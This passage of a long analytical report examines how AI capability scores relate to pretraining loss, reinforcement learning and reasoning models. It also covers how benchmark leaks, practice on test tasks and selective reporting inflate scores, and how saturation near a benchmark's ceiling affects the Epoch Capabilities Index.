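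Some of these pairs may be the same base model with different post-training. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reads Anthropic's chart as confirming that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 shared one pretrained model. Equal loss alone does not prove that, because two different training runs can end at the same loss. If the training data changed between GPT-4o and o3, some of the 22 points could come from better data rather than from RL or reasoning.

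### Is loss a lower bound on capability?

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). This is why Kaplan worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards heavier RL.

The table supports the second half of this claim. GPT-4o scored 127 at a loss of 0.904, and within a year a model with the same loss scored 15 points higher. There must be some limit to how much post-training can improve a given base model's score, but nobody has measured it.

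The lower bound depends on the developer as well as the loss. A company that has learned to train o3 can apply the same methods to its next base model, so if that base model has a lower loss, the resulting model should be at least as good as o3. This can fail between companies or after a change of training data, as it did for Mayilvahanan and colleagues' model trained on the Pile.

The lower bound is also hard to estimate. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher with 0.028 less loss, a gain of 3.6 points per 0.01. Extending that line to GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 gives a minimum score of 178. Astra scored 176.4, slightly below that estimate, even though OpenAI had spent another 21 months improving its RL. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the gain was only 1.7 points per 0.01, and a line with that slope gives 151. Kaplan's rule is therefore useful for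 ranking one company's successive models, but not for calculating a minimum score from a loss.

### Did reasoning models speed up progress?

If RL and longer reasoning raised scores this much, capability trends should have changed when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, the WeirdML V2 coding index, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the next six months.

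On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up in a single step. It also can't separate the causes, because heavier RL, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of one another.

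WeirdML V2 was the exception, possibly because of its limits on attempts and tools. Another possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. Progress may not have sped up in areas such as legal advice or writing, where checking is harder.

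In an earlier test, Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. That early date is only weak evidence that something other than reasoning models caused the speedup. Reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope, and because the two fitted lines have to meet, the fit can account for a jump only by placing the bend too early. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, the lines move apart by 8 points a year, so a jump of just 3.3 points in September would move the bend back five months, to April.

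### One speed-up per company

nostalgebraist's comparison of companies, in which OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, is an argument against treating the industry as a single trend. Each company came to dominate the records after its own speed-up. If the industry as a whole had doubled its pace twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company doubled its own pace once.

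This matters because people attribute the first speed-up to RL and reasoning, while many attribute the second to AI systems helping with AI research. Mowshowitz relays METR's view that such help probably accounts for most of Anthropic's speed-up. nostalgebraist asks why the second speed-up needs a new explanation when a later move to large-scale RL would look the same.

nostalgebraist's account has to explain why Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster in February 2025, when it was already selling a reasoning model. Scores rose 10.5 points between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet over eight months, or about 16 points a year, close to Anthropic's pace until October 2025. The account therefore requires Anthropic's early RL to have been too small to change the trend. METR's finding that total training compute did not grow faster is compatible with this, because Anthropic could have moved compute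 from pretraining to RL without changing the total.

OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily. According to a chart dprkay cites, the top tenth of them were each using at least $7,500 of AI a day by mid-August 2026. If that kind of help had doubled the pace of research, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. But from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, its models gained 27.4 AECI points in 19 months, or 17 a year, which is only a little faster than the industry's trend after 2024. This supports nostalgebraist's view, though an average over 19 months could hide a speed-up in the last few. Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against it, because a delayed switch to RL explains a faster pace but not one that keeps increasing. Those models gained 10.5 points from August to November, when even Anthropic's doubled pace of 29 points a year would have given about 7.

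### Does RL add ability or bring out what is there?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL only improves reliability, the base model should catch up with the RL-trained model as k grows.

The base model can overtake the RL-trained model when each gets many attempts per problem. In an invented benchmark, the base model solves each problem in 5% of its attempts. After RL, the model solves half of the problems in 90% of its attempts and never solves the rest, because training has concentrated its attempts on the methods that earned rewards.

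| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 5 | 23% | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which tested openly available models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The base models also assigned a fairly high probability to the RL-trained models' solutions, so they could already produce them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL as then practised made models more likely to find solutions already within the base models' reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

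One reply is that a model with enough attempts can get the right answer by luck. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues examined some of the base models' solutions by hand and found correct reasoning for most of the hard problems they checked. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an AIME attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the base model however many attempts both had.

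Another reply is that the RL was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They also took measures to stop it from settling on a few methods. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original was weak. On some mathematics tasks where the original was already strong, the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The original model's developers had already trained it on a stronger model's written reasoning, so it was not a plain base model.

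Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to "have" an ability. A base model gives every possible text some probability, so in a sense it already contains every solution. But if a task has 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts (0.8^50). If RL raises each step to 99%, the model will complete the task 60% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it was too unreliable to use for the whole task. Someone deciding whether a model is useful or dangerous should count this as a new ability, even if someone studying how RL works would not.

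The evidence from 2026 has not settled the question. Raschka's view that post-training gives a model access to knowledge it gained in pretraining is close to that of Yue and colleagues. The lack of a speed-up on WeirdML also fits the idea that RL improves a model's performance on the kinds of work it is trained on more than its general ability. But the experiments behind the dispute used models of at most 32 billion parameters and far less RL than leading developers now use, so they provide little evidence about where the limit lies for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

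### Why a fall in loss can reach the scores late

A model can learn through RL only from problems that it sometimes solves. If all of its attempts at a problem fail, no attempt is better than another and there is nothing to reinforce. A better base model solves more problems at least occasionally, so it can learn from more of them.

Suppose a solution depends on 40 decisive tokens, and the base model's average loss on them falls from 0.25 to 0.11, about as much as OpenAI's pretraining loss fell between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The chance of success on one attempt, by the exact-match formula, rises from e^(−10), or 0.005%, to e^(−4.4), or 1.2%. Both base models would score close to zero on a benchmark that counts first attempts. But if RL makes 64 attempts at each such problem, the new model will succeed at least once on 55% of the problems, compared with 0.3% for the old one. The improvement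 in pretraining would then appear in the scores only after RL had made those rare successes reliable. If loss on the decisive tokens fell by only half as much, the model would succeed at least once on only about 5% of the problems, so the benefit depends heavily on which tokens improve.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found support for this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They used artificial reasoning problems to control exactly what each model had seen. RL extended what a model could do only when the practice problems were difficult for it but not out of reach. RL carried a skill over to a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting.

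The length of the delay is uncertain. dprkay guesses that advances in pretraining take three to six months longer to show up than advances in post-training. OpenAI's loss began its steep fall in February 2026 and the best public scores rose above their old trend after June, which would fit that guess. But Anthropic set those records, and its own loss had not fallen in the same way, so the timing may be a coincidence. A more direct hint is that Anthropic's unreleased August model scored 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.2 at almost the same loss. If the two share a base model, which Anthropic has not said, three more months of post-training added those 3.6 points.

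dprkay also suspects that RL already takes so large a share of training compute that the share may be unable to double again. If so, developers can no longer raise scores as they did in 2024 and 2025, by moving compute from pretraining to RL, and their scores should start to follow their losses more closely. A delayed benefit from the 2026 fall in loss would be visible in OpenAI's next few models, whose scores should keep rising for some months even if their loss does not improve.

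## How much do leaked questions and training for the test inflate scores?

When researchers deliberately trained models on test questions, accuracy rose by about 19 points on average. Among published models, the measured effect of leaks is usually a few points or less. Training on tasks similar to those in a benchmark matters more than these leaks. It accounts for newer models' apparent leads over older ones of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Neither kind of gain requires a lower pretraining loss.

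### Four ways to raise a score without lowering loss

The simplest cause of inflated scores is an exact leak, in which the training data include the benchmark's questions, often with the answers. A benchmark of 500 questions with 200 tokens each has 100,000 tokens, or one part in 100 million of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. The model can memorise these questions and gain many points. Its loss on ordinary held-out text stays the same, because that text does not contain the questions.

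*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data as material that may remain in the training data after the exact questions are deleted. A model trained on this material learns how to solve particular problems, which make up a tiny share of the text used to measure its loss.

Developers can also train on the test task without using any test questions. For example, they might add thousands of multiple-choice exercises to the training data so that the model learns to reply with the letter of an option. Such exercises are rare in web pages and rarer in code, so learning them barely changes the average pretraining loss. If the exercises are added in post-training, that loss doesn't change at all.

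Selective reporting can raise a published score without changing the model. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, which may all have the same loss, on a 200-task benchmark where chance alone moves a score by about 3.3 points. If the chance errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 5 points above that version's true level on average.

### What a leak does to measured growth

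Suppose a model can truly solve 50% of a benchmark's questions, but 20% of the questions have leaked and it gets 95% of those right. Its score is

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 95% = 59%

Leaked questions raise a model's score by c × (m − a), where c is the share of questions that leaked, m is the model's accuracy on those questions, and a is the accuracy it would have without the leak. A leak can therefore add less to the score of a stronger model.

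| True ability | Score with 20% leaked | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| 50% | 59% | 9 points |
| 80% | 83% | 3 points |
| 95% | 95% | none |

A leak can therefore make progress look slower or faster than it is. If both an old and a new model have seen the leaked questions, a true rise from 50% to 80% appears as a rise from 59% to 83%, or 24 points instead of 30. If only the new model has seen them, the rise appears to be 33 points. (A leak into a new, cheap model would likewise make the price of a given score seem to fall too fast.)

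If GPT-4o and o3 share nearly the same pretraining, any questions that leaked into the pretraining data raised both models' scores, and raised the weaker model's more. In that case, only leaks in later training could have made the gain from GPT-4o to o3 look larger than it was.

### Freshly written copies of old tests

The most direct check is to write new questions like the old ones and compare models' scores on the two sets. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, that matched the originals in number of steps and size of answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Under time pressure, people also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old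 ones.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, with consistent drops across the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. A model that can solve 95% of such problems gains almost nothing from having seen them, so this result doesn't prove that the developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues also lean towards explaining the result by the models' ability rather than by clean training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

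Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models with the largest drops assigned unusually high probability to the GSM8K text, as models that had memorised it would. The rank correlation between the size of the drop and the probability of the text was only 0.36. One model with a large drop gave the text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models, whose public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, showed almost no drop. The researchers suggest that some developers had collected training problems similar to those in GSM8K or chosen the version of a model that scored best on the benchmark.

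*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reports a larger test. It compares accuracy on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, because a model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. To calibrate the method, Xiao and Cheng used 74 models that other researchers had trained under known conditions, most of them on leaked test questions. A standard leak added 18.7 points, while training on the benchmark's legitimate practice questions had no significant effect.

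They then examined 47 published models. After correction, the median advantage on the original wording was zero, and it was at most 3.5 points in 95% of cases. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Rankings on the original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. By contrast, one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K.

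This is good evidence that leaks rarely decided which of these models ranked higher. It is weaker evidence about how much leaks inflated scores, because Xiao and Cheng corrected each result by subtracting the same gap in a Llama 2 model that they treated as clean. If Llama 2 had also seen the questions, the subtraction would hide a leak that all the models shared. The 47 models also date from 2024 or earlier.

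### The same problem in other words

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for leaks that ordinary filters miss. They searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that differ in wording from a test question but teach the model to solve it. The search covered all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data. They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

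Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten copies of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 85% and 88%, both on those questions and on the other half, for which the model had seen no copies. Scores on a related set of detective puzzles did not improve. They call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves across the benchmark but not on similar tasks. The detective puzzles are a poor control, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them.

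In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed four rewritten copies of each leaked question into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the questions without copies than models trained on clean data. Part of Olmo's gain came from the clean version getting worse during training. The researchers took the rate of four copies from MBPP, whose exercises are so basic that ordinary code is full of them. One, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. They found no natural copies of MuSR puzzles in the data they searched. A gain of ten points is therefore plausible for textbook problems but probably too high for unusual ones.

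### Practising the kind of task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, a difference that was not statistically significant.

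Memorised questions probably don't explain the newer models' original lead. On ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, and newer models had no advantage under that method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as lettered options, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU by answer text instead of lettered options removed nearly all of their lead there. The newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than learning more of the facts that MMLU tests.

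Giving models the same practice also made their scores easier to predict from pretraining. Among the older models, a simple curve based on compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after 64,000 practice examples. With practice, MMLU scores began to climb at about a twentieth of the compute needed without it. Some of the jumps that researchers called emergent may therefore show when a model learned the format of a test rather than when it acquired the knowledge. Models from different developers also get different practice, which is one reason loss predicts scores poorly across developers.

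Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much the best score at each level of compute had improved since November 2023. When all the models had equal practice, that improvement shrank by a factor of five to six. This result covers only progress per unit of compute among openly available base models, so the same reduction may not apply to the industry's overall gains.

Wang and Heckel (2026) make a similar comparison for reinforcement learning (RL) in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Published versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, each with extra training, scored 27 points higher on average than their base model. Wang and Heckel gave the base model and all of these versions a short course of RL, first on one problem with its answer, then on the benchmark's questions with the model's own most common answer as the target. The lead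 almost disappeared. A little practice had given the base model most of what the longer training had added. This does not show that RL is useless, because the practice was itself RL. Models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model kept an advantage.

Developers can tailor pretraining data to a benchmark without copying its questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains models on the most similar ones. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so a filter for copied text would find little to remove.

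### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers checked in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, which lowers the highest score a model can reach without having seen the answers.

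Flawed tests also increase the effect of leaks, because a model that remembers the original repair knows the details the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that was specified in later release notes but not in the task. Those 31 tasks added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI did not say how many of the 31 solutions depended on memory, so 6.2 points is closer to an upper limit on this effect than an estimate.

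To test for leaks directly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to draw out anything they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. The test shows that some tasks were in the models' training data, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

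OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

### Choosing which result to publish

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of their models there and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories in the three months they monitored.

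*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured the benefit of entering a model more than once by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulated the practice, but it gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

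The arena's operators dispute how large these effects are. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead on the arena's scale means winning less than 52% of votes, compared with about 64% for a 100-point lead. The response also points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation confuses picking a version that got lucky with picking one that is better. On this view, benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find the better version.

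The 11-point figure assumes that all the versions are equally good. A reply reported by The Decoder calls this unrealistic, because real versions often differ in ability. Both sides can be right, because luck explains only a small and temporary part of the gain, and the rest comes from real differences in what voters like. But a company that enters 27 versions can find the one voters like best, so the ranking partly measures how many versions each company tried. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard isn't necessarily the one the company sells.

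### Why leaks are hard to detect

Developers usually search their training data for long strings of text that match a test question. GPT-3's filter looked for 13 matching words in a row and GPT-4's for 50 matching characters. When Spiesberger and colleagues tested these and other published filters on duplicates they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Comparing meaning works better but takes more computation. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Checking those five million or so pairs is feasible, but doing the same for trillions of tokens of web text is not. Outsiders can't run any of these searches unless the developer publishes the training data.

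Another way to estimate the inflation is to compare models trained before a benchmark came out with models trained after it. Xiao and Cheng examined one collection of 12 models and found none old enough for a clean comparison on 9 of 11 benchmarks. Older models are also weaker, so a gap between the groups may reflect ability instead of leaks.

Rewriting the questions avoids that problem but can change their difficulty. On HellaSwag, models that hadn't trained on the test questions scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals because the paraphrases were harder. The method also doesn't detect models that trained on paraphrased questions. Xiao and Cheng detected those only by adding newly written questions, on which the models scored 33 points lower than on the paraphrases.

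Private test sets prevent most leaks, but the evaluator still has to send the questions to a company's servers to test its model. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues kept a few GSM1k problems in reserve. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about evaluators that hide parts of their process. Outsiders could not have found the broken tests that OpenAI found in its audits if the benchmark had been private.

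### Held-out text can leak too

Leaks can also distort loss measurements. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of a mathematics benchmark to pretraining data and measured the loss on that benchmark. With a single copy, almost all the models reached a lower loss than the estimated minimum for training on clean data. Training on additional fresh text weakened the effect.

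Even OpenAI's private code may have near-duplicates elsewhere, such as functions that programmers copied from open-source projects. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that string matching doesn't catch near-duplicates, and that developers can also leak information by repeatedly testing on the same held-out data. If OpenAI chooses between training methods by their loss on one sample of code, its models will gradually fit that sample better, even if they never train on it.

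A small leak could noticeably change the curve. Suppose loss on leaked tokens falls from 0.90 to 0.10. If 1% of the sample had leaked, the average loss would fall by 0.008, more than a third of a year's progress at the pre-2026 rate. But nearly 18% of the sample would have to leak between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra to produce the whole fall of 0.141 between them. Near-duplicates could exaggerate the bend in the curve in 2026, but they are unlikely to have caused it.

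### When practice counts as real ability

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban the practice, and athletes came to see it as a good way to prepare. The researchers recommend giving every language model the same practice before comparing them.

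The argument holds when users want the practised task itself. Someone who wants software repaired benefits from a model that has practised repairing software, even if it improved at nothing else. Few people need a model that is good at choosing between lettered options, so the argument applies much less to MMLU. A score can also understate what a model could do if the model hasn't practised the task. Wang and Heckel found that base models scored poorly at first on a clinical diagnosis benchmark but matched doctors' accuracy after brief practice.

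Practice must also carry over to new cases. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which looks like real learning. But when Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from Chatbot Arena, its win rate on a test built from arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while it improved little on other tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably train on every common task instead of aiming for general ability, but doubt that such a model would perform as well on unfamiliar ones.

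Practice can distort a forecast even when it is useful, because much of the gain comes only once. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, older models often improved by more than ten points with practice, while newer models, which had probably already been trained this way, improved much less. A trend fitted to the years when developers were adding this practice will overestimate later progress on the same tasks, unless another source of gains replaces it.

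## What happens to scores near a benchmark's ceiling, and can a combined index correct for it?

Near a benchmark's ceiling, a large gain in ability adds only a few points, so a small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated ability. The ECI corrects for much of this because it includes harder benchmarks, which can separate models that score near the ceiling on easier ones. Its rankings are fairly reliable, but the distances between models depend on assumptions that we cannot fully test using benchmark scores.

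### What the last few points are worth

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and recent cases have surprised even people who expected fast progress. Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026). He had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but models reached 94% by September.

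Scores this high are hard to interpret because the curve that links ability to score is usually S-shaped. On the simplest such curve, the logistic, equal gains in ability add equal amounts to the log-odds of the score:

log-odds = ln(share right / share wrong)

| Score | Log-odds | Score after ability rises by 1 | Error in estimated ability from a one-point scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 73% | 0.04 |
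| 80% | 1.39 | 92% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 96% | 0.11 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 98% | 0.21 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 99.3% | 0.51 |

The same gain in ability raises a score of 50% by 23 points but a score of 98% by just over one point. A one-point scoring error therefore changes the estimate of ability about 13 times as much at 98% as at 50%.

Steady progress can therefore look like a rapid rise followed by a stall. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions range from chemistry to law, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% in spring 2026, a gain of 1.65 in log-odds. Three more gains of the same size would take the score to 81%, then 96%, then 99%.

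Chance errors in scores get smaller near the ceiling. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points at a score of 50% and 1 point at 98%, but on a log-odds scale of ability it grows from 0.14 to 0.5. Errors with other causes, such as a faulty answer key or an unusual prompt, may not shrink.

A faulty answer key also lowers the ceiling. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, for instance, the ceiling is 95%. A model that scores 94% then has 98.9% of the available marks, which corresponds to log-odds of 4.5. An evaluator who assumes a ceiling of 100% would calculate log-odds of 2.8.

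By the same reasoning, the serious flaws that OpenAI found in about 16% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks would put its ceiling near 84% for a model that has never seen the answers. But models can still pass some flawed tasks. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks broken, and the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

### How the ECI links old tests to new ones

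The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They describe every score with one formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute.

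Missing scores have little effect on a combined index as long as some models have taken both easy and hard tests. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of AIME, a school mathematics exam, and 19% on FrontierMath, so the index must place FrontierMath well above the mock AIME in difficulty.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 12% |
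| C | not tested | 50% |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0. Model A scored 50% on it, so A's capability is also 0. Model B scored 88%, which has log-odds of 2, so B's capability is 2. On the hard benchmark, B scored 12%, which has log-odds of −2, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2 above B's capability, at 4. Model C scored 50% there, so C's capability is 4. Models A and C have no benchmark in common, but the formula predicts that C would score 98% on the easy one and A 2% on the hard one.

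These units are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Two reference points fix the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and B were those two models, each unit would equal 10 ECI points and C would be at 170.

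A benchmark's slope depends on how similar its questions are in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 equally difficult questions separate models precisely within a narrow range, while 1,000 questions of varying difficulty cover a wider range less precisely. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model therefore has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

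In the invented example, the four scores do not determine the slopes. If the hard benchmark's slope is 2 rather than 1, the same scores put both its difficulty and model C's capability at 3, or 160 on the ECI. This halves C's lead over B but leaves the models in the same order. More tests would help, but the predicted scores are similar for both slopes. With a slope of 1, model C should score 98% on the easy benchmark and model A should score 1.8% on the hard one. With a slope of 2, they should score 95% and 0.2%. The scores that would distinguish the two slopes are therefore near the ceiling and the floor, where they are least reliable as evidence.

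### What the index does with a score near 100%

Near a benchmark's ceiling, models with a wide range of capabilities get almost the same score, so a score there provides little information about a model's ECI. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would by itself fix a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points either way, while a score of 95% would fix it only to within about 4. These estimates assume equal noise at every score. If noise shrinks near the ceiling, as sampling error does, the second margin is closer to 1.7.

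*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version that gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It also treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, because the statistical model cannot handle a perfect score. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cutoff affects the results. Scores of 99% and 99.9% differ by 2.3 in log-odds. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, considered alone, that is a difference of more than 11 ECI points, though a model's other scores reduce the effect.

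The formula also assumes that every benchmark's ceiling is 100%. On the test with a 5% error rate, a model at 94% would look about 9 ECI points weaker than it is, again assuming a slope of 0.2. Epoch AI launched a series of benchmark audits in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). These audits could help it decide which benchmarks to trust.

Saturation could therefore hide some recent progress, but it can't explain why the ECI rose so much less in 2026 than the fall in OpenAI's loss would have implied a year earlier. At 2025's ratio of ECI gains to loss reductions, the frontier would have gained about 76 points between GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Fable 5.2, which is 58 more than it did. If Fable 5.2 really were 58 points more capable than its ECI indicates, the difference would raise a score of 10% to 92%, even on a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's. But Fable 5.2 is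 on the index, and Epoch AI's current rule requires a model to have four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

### Firmer rankings than distances

The ECI ranks models more reliably than it measures the gaps between them, but it can't separate models with similar scores. In early September 2026, Epoch AI listed Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol between 161.1 and 162.5. Each had a 90% interval about six points wide, or roughly five months of progress at the recent rate.

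Some gaps between models' scores have changed little as Epoch AI added models and benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used different units in 2025, but their scores are easy to convert to Epoch AI's scale because both lists include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The converted scores for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and o3 are 125, 137 and 147. Epoch AI's scores for the same models in September 2026 were 126, 138 and 147.

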